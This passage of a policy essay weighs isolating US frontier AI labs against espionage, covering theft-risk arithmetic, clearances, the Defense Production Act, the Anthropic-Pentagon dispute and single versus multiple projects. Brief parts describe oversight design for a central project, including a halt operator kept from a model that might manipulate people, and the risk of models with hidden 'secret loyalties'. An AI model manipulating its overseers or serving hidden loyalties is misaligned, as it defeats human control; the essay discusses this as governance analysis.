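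Aschenbrenner's 10% is therefore an example, not a finding. Isolation might slow a well-prepared lab by less than that, particularly if AI systems do most of the research, since working in a windowless room would not affect them. A lab that moved in a hurry and lost a fifth of its best people could slow down by much more.

### When a slower lab comes out ahead

*Situational Awareness* answers the complaint that isolation slows research by arguing that the United States is better off with 90% of its speed as an advantage than with no advantage because China has stolen everything. This is true as stated, but it assumes that theft is certain without isolation and impossible with it. The argument also compares speeds, when the aim should be to protect the lead, which a small loss of speed reduces every month.

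A simple model can include both points. Let L be the American lead in months, s the fraction by which isolation slows research, and T the number of months isolation lasts. Let p be the probability of a theft during that time without isolation, and q the probability with it. Suppose that China keeps up its usual pace, so isolation shortens the lead by sT months, and that a theft erases the lead. The expected lead is then (L − sT)(1 − q) with isolation and L(1 − p) without. Isolation is better if it gives the larger expected lead, which happens when p exceeds 1 − (1 − q)(1 − sT/L).

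Suppose the lead is seven months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models have been behind on average, and isolation lasts two years. The risk of theft under isolation, q, is set at 10%, close to the "single digits" that Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought a government project could achieve. If isolation slows research by 10%, it uses up 2.4 months of the lead and is worthwhile only if the risk of theft without it is above about 41%.

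| Slowdown | Minimum risk of theft that justifies isolation, with a 7-month lead | The same, with an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 10% | 41% | 22% |
| 20% | 72% | 34% |
| 30% | None: the lead is gone anyway | 46% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. The table includes an 18-month column because Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of one or two years, and the column shows how much his argument depends on that lead. A country that is far ahead has time to be careful, but one that is seven months ahead cannot accept a 30% slowdown for two years at any level of risk.

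The unnamed expert thought China would probably still succeed after a private crash programme, which puts the risk, p, above 50%. If p is 50% and the lead is seven months, isolation is worthwhile as long as it slows research by less than 13%. If p is 20%, the limit falls to about 3%, and even a well-run air gap might slow research by more than that. The public record of espionage against the labs is not good enough to establish which figure is closer to the truth.

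The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. A theft might not erase the whole lead, since the thief also needs chips to use what was stolen. If it erased only half, p would have to exceed 75% in the seven-month example with a 10% slowdown. Aschenbrenner thinks a theft could do more than erase the lead. He expects China to be able to build a 100-gigawatt cluster much more easily than the United States, so a Chinese lab with equal models might go on to win.

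The seven-month lead may also be too low a starting point. Epoch AI measured it while the labs were fairly open to spies, so it already reflects any Chinese theft. If theft was helping Chinese labs keep up, stopping it would widen the lead during the two years and make up for some of the lost speed. Isolating the training site would do little to widen the lead if Chinese labs kept up through their own research, published papers and distillation.

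Some months of lead also matter more than others. If the safety work that Aschenbrenner wants the lead for needs at least six months, a slowdown that cuts the lead from seven months to 4.6 leaves too little time for it, even if nobody steals anything. The model also leaves out Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons, because it assumes that every leading American lab isolates itself.

The slowdown has a large effect on the answer and is the easiest input to measure. A lab could put a few research teams behind an air gap for six months, leave similar teams outside, and compare how many experiments each team finished. Labs have no comparable way to test how hard Chinese intelligence will try.

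## Whether the US government could run and secure such a project

Isolation is worthwhile only if it makes theft much less likely. Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought a government project could reduce the risk of China stealing the weights to single digits. Suppose the risk at a government site were 30% instead of 10%. With the same seven-month lead and 10% slowdown as before, isolation would be worthwhile only if the risk without it were above 54%, up from 41%. The case for isolation therefore depends on how well the government keeps secrets, and its record is mixed.

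### Powers that companies lack

**Criminal penalties.** A lab employee who steals trade secrets already faces up to ten years in prison per count, or 15 if prosecutors prove an intent to benefit a foreign government. Ding received less than one year. The Espionage Act allows life imprisonment, and in some cases death, for passing national defence information to a foreign government. It also punishes gross carelessness, which trade-secret law does not.

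These penalties are the hardest of the state's powers to extend to such a project. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A training method that a company invented with its own money normally meets none of these conditions. To classify it, the government would have to fund the research under contract, buy the method, or get a new law from Congress.

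**Vetting.** The government can make vetting a condition of access to secrets, though it cannot force anyone to undergo it. It can also search files that no private firm can see, such as intelligence agencies' records on foreign spies. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraph tests but lets the government test some contractors' staff. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, says roughly 984,000 industry staff are already in the government's continuous vetting system. Neither the government nor a company can stop a civilian from resigning, so Aschenbrenner's "less freedom to leave" would be difficult to arrange in either a government or a private project.

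**Armed protection.** A lab can hire armed guards, but the forces that protect nuclear weapons sites have federal powers of arrest and clearer authority to use deadly force. Companies also generally may not jam or shoot down drones. Congress has set a precedent for expanding private guards' powers by allowing the nuclear regulator to let guards at private nuclear power plants carry machine guns that other laws would forbid.

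The NSA knows how foreign services break into computers because it watches them and does the same to others. It could share much of this knowledge by attacking a lab's systems, with the lab's consent, and explaining what failed. Mahmood suggested voluntary exercises like this, covering everything from the systems that collect training data to the storage of weights. Harris and Harris also want a quick way to declassify warnings, since a lab engineer without a clearance cannot read most of them. The NSA might still hold back its best methods, because a defence can reveal the attack it is meant to stop.

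### The government's own losses

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people, most of whom had applied for security clearances. Their forms listed debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign contacts. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The hackers had used a contractor's login, and the agency's inspector general had been warning about its security for years. The stolen files probably cover many of the older people a secure AI site would hire.

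Hackers have kept breaching federal systems since then. In 2020 Russian hackers reached several departments through an update to SolarWinds network software. In December 2024 Chinese hackers got into Treasury workstations with a key stolen from another supplier. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter some systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the wider campaign. The government reported no loss of classified information in any of these cases.

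The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into telecoms companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. It also spent most of 2024 inside a state's Army National Guard network. The telecoms breach was partly a failure of corporate security, but the industry had worked closely with federal agencies for decades, and that did not keep the hackers out.

Insiders, including Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013, have also taken large numbers of secrets from classified networks not connected to the public internet.

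### Ordinary agencies and the best-protected programmes

A government AI project is better compared with programmes that had strict compartments, few staff and plenty of money than with the personnel agency, where nobody proposes to store model weights. One example is the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981 and which the Air Force did not acknowledge until 1988. Lockheed, a private company, built it under government secrecy rules.

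Even the best programmes have had security failures besides the Soviet spies at Los Alamos. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building that stores weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans on it before a guard confronted them. The plant had armed guards, cameras and motion sensors, but some of the equipment was broken and staff had become used to false alarms.

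The loss of the NSA's hacking tools is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights, because the tools were also files that worked for anyone who had a copy. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish them, and how it got them is still not publicly known. North Korean and Russian hackers then used one of the tools in attacks that shut down hospitals and shipping companies. Most of the isolation proposals rely on the NSA for advice.

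This comparison is biased in ways that are hard to correct. Programmes that keep their secrets may never become public, which raises the failure rate in the known record, but undetected thefts don't become public either, which lowers it. The evidence suggests that the government's best programmes are much harder to steal from than its ordinary offices. It does not establish that the risk to an AI project would be below 10%, particularly if the project were large. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers.

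The government has learned from some of its failures. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency began to treat every trusted insider as a possible threat. It required two people to approve risky tasks, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and brought in independent audits. Companies can also take these measures, and Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to its model weights.

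### How long a clearance takes

ClearanceJobs reports the following average times, in days, for a defence company's employee to get a first clearance in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

If a lab applied for Top Secret clearances for its whole research staff at once, a typical clearance would take about eight months. Access to the most sensitive compartments would take longer.

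Official reports have given more flattering figures. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* shows that the average investigation time for high-risk posts, which include Top Secret ones, fell from 157 days to 60. That figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. If the 60-day and 97-day averages covered the same people, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days, but the groups differ slightly, so this is only a rough estimate. Researchers with relatives and property abroad are more likely than most applicants to be in the slowest tenth.

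The backlog of background investigations is growing again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. Automation may help. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official who describes using AI for very small decisions and then passing the results to a person. But the final decision now takes longer than the investigation, so faster record checks alone would save less time than the headline suggests.

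A project could also let people start before their full investigation is finished. The council estimates that about 80% of federal workers begin this way, on a preliminary decision based on checks such as fingerprints. This works for most government jobs, but at a site built to keep out Chinese intelligence, it would mean giving people access before investigators had finished looking at their foreign ties.

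### Where the researchers come from

Full security clearances generally go only to US citizens, which is a serious problem for American AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that 57% had earned their first degree in China and only 13% in the United States.

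The share of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree has risen by four percentage points since 2022. It was 38% then, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so it should now be about 42%. The Economist took a smaller sample from the same conference and got roughly 35%, about equal to the share with an American first degree. On either estimate, most elite researchers in the United States began their studies outside the country.

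These figures overstate the clearance problem in one way, because the country where someone took a first degree does not show their citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 leading researchers who had studied in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to work in China. Some of those who stayed have probably become citizens and could apply for a clearance.

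Conference authors may also differ from lab staff. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, although the credits included marketing and management staff. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab described half as being from China. One lab might therefore manage under a citizens-only rule that could ruin another.

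### The exception for foreign nationals

Harris and Harris would admit foreign researchers by expanding the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see some classified information. Under the rules for defence contractors, a person qualifies only if they have unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization covers information only up to the Secret level, and it excludes intelligence information and anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's own country.

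That last condition defeats the programme's purpose for Chinese nationals, because the government would have to approve the project's secrets for release to China before a Chinese citizen could see them. A British researcher might be able to work under it, but expanding the programme to Chinese nationals would mean rewriting its rules. The alternative is to leave most of the research unclassified and rely on private vetting, which would give up the stronger criminal penalties that were a reason for involving the state.

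### Whether researchers would come

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Harris and Harris accept that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco or live under surveillance. But they say many researchers see building superintelligence as a calling, and they suspect that many of the best would put up with an inconvenient site to avoid being left behind.

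Neither side has surveyed the researchers. Whether they would join probably depends on their alternatives. If the secure site had far more computing power than anyone else, people who wanted to work at the frontier would have to go there. If several private labs stayed open with similar models, a researcher could follow the same calling without leaving San Francisco. Gladstone's reply is therefore much more convincing for a single national project than for one isolated lab among several competitors.

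The scientists who moved to Los Alamos are a weak precedent for recruiting AI researchers to a secure site, because they moved during a world war and could see that important work in physics would be done there. Nevo's plan to restrict only the few people who handle model weights would avoid much of the recruitment problem, but it would protect training methods less well.

The project could also struggle to recruit foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants. China still attracts few foreign researchers, but the Carnegie Endowment found that 69% of Chinese-educated researchers now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. An American project would therefore recruit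 from a group that increasingly stays in China.

### Vetting by origin or ethnicity

The case for considering origin is that China pressures people of Chinese descent, as Harris and Harris describe, and that a Chinese law cited by Mahmood obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. On this view, investigators who ignored a person's links to China would be ignoring how China recruits.

The objection is that such vetting punishes people for their ancestry. One example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted a number of academics. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. A legal duty to help a spy agency is also not evidence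 that anyone has done so.

Even accurate screening would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose 1,000 researchers have close ties to China and five are spies. A test that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. Excluding all 54 from a site with a few hundred staff might be defensible, but treating them as suspects or ending their careers would not be.

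Discrimination can also damage security. In 1950 American officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. They held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. Ancestry is also an unreliable guide to loyalty, since three of the four known Soviet sources at Los Alamos were born in the United States.

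American law is meant to distinguish an applicant's ancestry from their exposure to foreign pressure. The executive order on access to classified information forbids discrimination by race or national origin, but investigators may consider relatives, property and contacts abroad. An official can therefore ask every applicant whether a foreign government could threaten their family. This is a fairer and more useful test than ethnicity, although its burden would still fall mostly on people born in China.

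A wrongly rejected applicant has few remedies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that courts should generally not review the merits of a clearance decision. The Civil Rights Act bans employers from discriminating by national origin, but makes an exception for people who fail a security requirement set under a statute or executive order. Harris and Harris want an order that would let labs dismiss staff on the basis of private checks, and it could bring those dismissals within the exception. A project that relied on the exception would need its own independent appeals process, because researchers could not count on a court to hear their appeal.

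### The agencies that would do the work

Gladstone's choice of the Energy Department to oversee a project looks less attractive after the cuts of 2025 and 2026. The GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit office, describes the department's NNSA as having its largest workload since the Cold War. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse 2026) reports that the agency has lost more staff than it recently gained and has reduced its oversight of nuclear material security. Contractors run the weapons laboratories and do most of the technical work, so the cuts affect the officials who supervise them, not necessarily the scientists at Los Alamos. Gladstone wanted the department mainly for that kind of supervision.

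*NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a reorganisation into five mission centres, which the agency expected to start setting up in October. Combining more of its work on AI and China could help the NSA protect AI labs. But *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) reports that the agency has been asking former employees to come back. The story appeared in the Daily Beast, a weaker source than an audit, but if it is right, the NSA is short of experienced people at a time when the labs might need them.

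CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is very small. In April 2026 Mahmood counted 20 to 30 full-time staff and $30 million in total funding since 2023, about one-eleventh of what Britain had committed to its equivalent. Two government documents from 2025 had given it at least 21 tasks. Most of its staff are engineers and machine-learning specialists, so they have the right skills, but there are too few of them to assess several labs' models and also help design a secure site. Mahmood wants Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier cluster.

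CISA, which Nevo wanted to audit software and help screen staff, has also lost roughly a third of its workforce, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets the rules for SCIFs, announced a 30% staff reduction in July, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Accrediting a data centre or vetting a lab's staff takes many hours of skilled labour, so these cuts could slow the work, although smaller agencies can sometimes work faster.

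The government also knows less about the labs than an outsider might expect. Harris and Harris point out that American intelligence agencies are not free to spy on American companies, while China's are. One former researcher told them that labs were trying to stop technical staff from talking to officials. Since then, voluntary testing agreements and the June 2026 order have given the government more access to finished models. Designing a secure site would also require officials to know how researchers work day to day, and most people who know that are at the labs.

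Congress could reverse the cuts if it thought AGI was close, and contractors could fill some of the gaps, but new staff would first have to be vetted. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells applicants to expect this to take nine to 12 months on average, so people offered jobs in December 2026 would typically start between September and December 2027.

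## Whether isolation requires nationalization or a single project

The government can protect a company it does not own by providing clearances, federal guards and advice from the NSA. Lockheed, for example, remained private while it built the F-117. A lab that does not want to isolate its training is a harder case, because the outcome then depends on what the law lets officials demand.

### Seven forms of control

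The table runs roughly from the weakest form of control to the strongest.

| Form of control | What it could do for security | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Give willing labs threat briefings, test attacks and help with vetting | A lab can refuse or leave |
| Procurement conditions | Make a supplier guard its weights, and perhaps its training site | A lab can give up the contract |
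| Regulation | Hold every lab to one standard, including an air gap or vetted staff | Congress would have to pass a law |
| Defence contracts | Put research under classification, with cleared staff | Covers only the work the government pays for |
| Defense Production Act | Speed up construction, demand reports on security, perhaps steer chips to approved sites | The broader powers are largely untested |
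| Forced merger | Reduce the number of sites to guard | No law clearly provides for it |
| Ownership | Let the state set every rule and absorb the lost sales | Needs willing sellers, or a new law and compensation |

More control does not automatically mean better security, since a regulation could impose every part of classified-grade isolation on a private lab.

The government relied mostly on voluntary agreements in 2026. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed one on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary audit might cover defences against spies, but a company that failed it could carry on training.

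Nuclear power is the closest precedent for regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the private companies that run reactors keep armed guards and screen their workers, so a licence can require both without a change of ownership. But the NRC does not require operators to design their plants to withstand attack by a foreign enemy of the United States, which it considers the government's job to prevent. A licence for frontier training would have to require more than the NRC does, or leave the hardest part of SL5 to the NSA. The frontier AI bills before Congress in 2026 would not clearly do either.

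Government ownership is the hardest arrangement to obtain. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. The government can buy shares from a willing company, as it did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but a minority stake gives it no control over the company's networks or guards. Full ownership would matter most if the government wanted to keep the best model off the market altogether, since a private lab needs the revenue.

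### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a way for the government to take control without buying anything. The president would use the Defense Production Act to make AI companies accept contracts for a central project, then use the act's power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to send the project the computing power it needs. If the project took nearly all suitable chips, nobody else could do a frontier training run, even though no law would forbid one. The companies would still belong to their shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the result could look much like nationalization, and that experts dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

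Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains why the law is uncertain. The power to make companies fill government orders first is well established, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The powers to compel new contracts and to allocate goods go much further. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since. The Act does not clearly require a company to supply something it does not already make, and the standard regulation lets companies refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording.

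The Defense Production Act is most useful for building a secure site and least useful for making a lab train there. Ordering a manufacturer to fill the site's order for electrical transformers before other customers' orders would be routine. The government could also use the act's information-gathering powers, which Biden used in 2023, to make labs describe their security. But no lab sells frontier training runs carried out by cleared staff on air-gapped systems, so a lab could argue that the government was demanding a new product.

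Allocation looks more promising, because the act lets the president allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Officials could, for example, let new chips go only to data centres that met SL4. This would in effect be a security regulation, and a company would challenge it.

The Defense Production Act is also temporary. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that it was due to expire in December and that nobody had tested such powers on frontier models. Trump said in September 2026 that existing laws, including this one, were enough to deal with threats from AI. Congress has renewed the act many times, but critics such as Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, think it has already become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

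### A central project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a central project. The paper proposes ways to make one less dangerous, based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

The design assumes air-gapped data centres, which nobody can shut down remotely, so the president could order an emergency halt only through a designated person inside the project. Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run through that person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it in writing, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

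A foreign agent on the staff could abuse this rule by raising false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk and relies on senior approval to limit each false alarm to about an hour. This is a real drawback for a site built on the assumption that spies will get in, but having no way to stop a dangerous model would be worse.

The researchers would also need permission to continue before and after pretraining, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to any more systems. Each time, they would have to present evidence of safety to an expert board, which could approve the next step only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such evidence may not exist for very advanced models, so the project should expect to pause.

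Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set one stopping rule without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if such a competitor overtook it. However, a central project would still face competition from China, and the project's leaders could use that as an excuse to lower their safeguards too.

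### Control by small steps

People who expect soft nationalization think the government will never need powers this broad. They argue that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for an industry with more than a trillion dollars of private money, tens of thousands of workers, and customers throughout the economy. Some frontier labs also belong to much larger companies. Taking over Google's lab would require separating it from a business that has planned its future around the lab's models, and shareholders would fight it in court. Many American officials believe that competition is why the country leads.

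On this view, the US government will tighten its control each time a new threat appears. It might first require labs to submit reports, then place permanent inspectors inside them, require approval for large training runs and demand seats on company boards. Full ownership would be a last resort, since a combination of milder measures would usually satisfy the security agencies. Unlike Aschenbrenner's contract model, this view does not assume that the labs will ever merge.

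No merger or takeover had happened by late 2026, which fits the account. The order of events fits it less well, because the government threatened to use one of its strongest powers early in the year and then turned to a weaker one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the American Security Project, a think tank, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions or lose a $200 million contract.

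On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to obtain its software anyway. Rozenshtein points out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treats it as indispensable. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the second threat by Friday and chosen the supply-chain label and a government-wide ban.

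In August, a federal judge in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

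Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use a model, so it is only indirect evidence about security. It suggests that procurement conditions have little influence on a lab that strongly objects to them, because Anthropic kept its terms and accepted the loss of most of its Pentagon business. A lab might also give up government business rather than accept an air gap that it expected to set its research back by months.

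The threat of the Defense Production Act may matter more than the act itself. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour. The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour, though other companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Such threats also reduce political support for the act. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using it as a weapon against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement that sustains it (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). An official who later wanted to use the act for secure data centres would need that support.

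### The request to pause cryptography research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

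VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs paused. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

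Two competing private companies limited who knows a result and kept the method secret, which is much of what a government compartment would do, without a change of ownership. This is the best recent evidence that a lab can be persuaded to isolate a particular secret. But the labs had their own reasons to do so, since the weaknesses affect systems they use, and no outsider has confirmed how well they protect the findings. A government that owned the labs could also have ordered the pause.

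The case also shows that secrecy may gain little time. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a Chinese lab with a good enough model could find them without stealing anything.

The request also fits poorly with the soft nationalization account, whose supporters expected Washington not to slow American AI research without an agreement that included China. The pause is a small exception because it covered one narrow subject. But VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He does not identify the models, the reasons or his sources. If he is right, nominally voluntary agreements already give officials something close to a veto over release, though not over where a lab trains.

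### One project or several

Even a government that could compel every lab would have to choose between securing them separately and combining them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this choice carefully. It concludes that the answer is very unclear, but that a single project is probably worse because it would concentrate power.

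A single project would end competition between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could also restrain the companies without merging them. Some competition is useful, since labs look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling the country's chips might speed up American research and widen the lead, leaving more time to stop development later. But bureaucracy might slow the project, China might respond by combining its own labs, and leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop.

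A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and closer ties to the intelligence agencies. Forethought expected these advantages to make its model weights harder to steal. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so China would probably attack it sooner and with more effort. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead give several private labs the same help or require them to meet the same standard. Forethought could not tell which of these effects would be larger. It thought a single project was more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

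The main reply is that having several projects means more places to defend. Suppose that five labs each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Each lab would have to cut its own risk to about 2% to bring that down to 10%. More labs also mean more people who know how to build the most dangerous models, and more chances for a serious mistake.

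This arithmetic exaggerates the difference in some ways. The labs buy from the same suppliers, so their risks are not independent, and a theft from the fifth-best lab yields only the fifth-best model. A single project that faced three times the risk of one lab would have a 30% chance of losing its weights, slightly higher than the 27% chance that at least one of three separate labs would lose theirs.

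The reply is stronger for algorithmic secrets than for weights because, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, competing labs often know the same methods. A single project would solve this problem, but so would a strict minimum standard for every lab.

Some people support a single project because they think one is coming anyway and would rather have a good version early. Forethought disagrees that it is inevitable. Training costs may reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, there would be room for at least two companies. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and the government can be heavily involved through contracts without combining the labs.

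### A multinational facility

A third option is a facility that several governments run together. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a strict version, a highly secure Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought calls work in progress, examines how governments could develop AGI together. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

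In a podcast on the series, Forethought discusses an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat was the international organisation that ran communications satellites from 1964. Its members invested in the system and voted in proportion to their shares, of which the United States initially held about 61%. A similar arrangement might let the United States join an AGI project without giving up control, while its allies received income, access and some influence.

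A coalition that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would make most of the world's advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, which would reduce the security problem of untrusted parts that Gladstone describes. But each member would also bring its own staff and vetting. The United States relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

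The security needs of an international project depend heavily on whether China is a member. A coalition without China would face most of the same adversaries as an American project and give them more ways in. If China joined, the facility would no longer need to keep its work secret from Chinese intelligence, but it would have to stop each member from taking a copy of the weights for itself. The members could require several governments to approve any copying. They would also need a way to verify that nobody was training a rival model elsewhere, and the technology for that is not ready.

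### Secrecy and the abuse of power

The strongest reason to avoid a single isolated project is that whoever controlled the only superintelligence could use it against political opponents or to stay in office. Forethought argues that competing labs make this harder because they employ people outside the project who are skilled enough to notice wrongdoing and have a reason to expose it. They could, for example, find a "secret loyalty", a model's hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. Competition also forces a lab to sell its best systems, so it can't keep all of their power for itself.

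Isolation would weaken these checks further. METR and Redwood Research published reports on OpenAI's July incident. If the training had been classified, they would have needed clearances to investigate and permission to publish.

Forethought suggests limiting a central project's role, perhaps to pretraining and safety tests. The project would then give private companies access to models slightly behind its best, which they would adapt and sell. This suits isolation fairly well, because the most valuable model would stay in the facility. For a world with several projects, Forethought also suggests making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. On Aschenbrenner's figures, those models would be about a year old. Since Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, China might gain little by stealing them. But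 Forethought has not seen a plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes more checks inside the project:

- **A civilian board** of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to block a training run or the internal use of a model. Its members could be appointed like those of the NRC, by the president with the Senate's approval.
- **Specialist auditors**, perhaps under their own inspector general, and a separate team that only estimates risk, so that the people who want to continue do not also decide how dangerous it is.
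- **A dissent channel** that must resolve a complaint and not merely record it. A representative could present the case so that the researcher stayed anonymous.
- **Wider protection for whistleblowers.** Contractors now have protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering a test of reasonable belief instead.

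These are sensible measures against accidents, and a dissent channel would have helped the Chicago scientists whose petition never reached Truman. They are weaker against a president who wants to misuse the project, because the board would judge only technical safety, not how the government used the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse puts concentration of power outside the paper's scope. Appointments are also a weak point. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the NRC and more than a dozen inspectors general, the two kinds of official on which the proposal is modelled.

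Keeping the labs private does not remove the problem if officials control them in secret. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because Hegseth had acted in public. If the NSA quietly rejects a lab's unreleased model, the lab may decide that it would lose too much goodwill by suing, and nobody else will know there was a decision to challenge.
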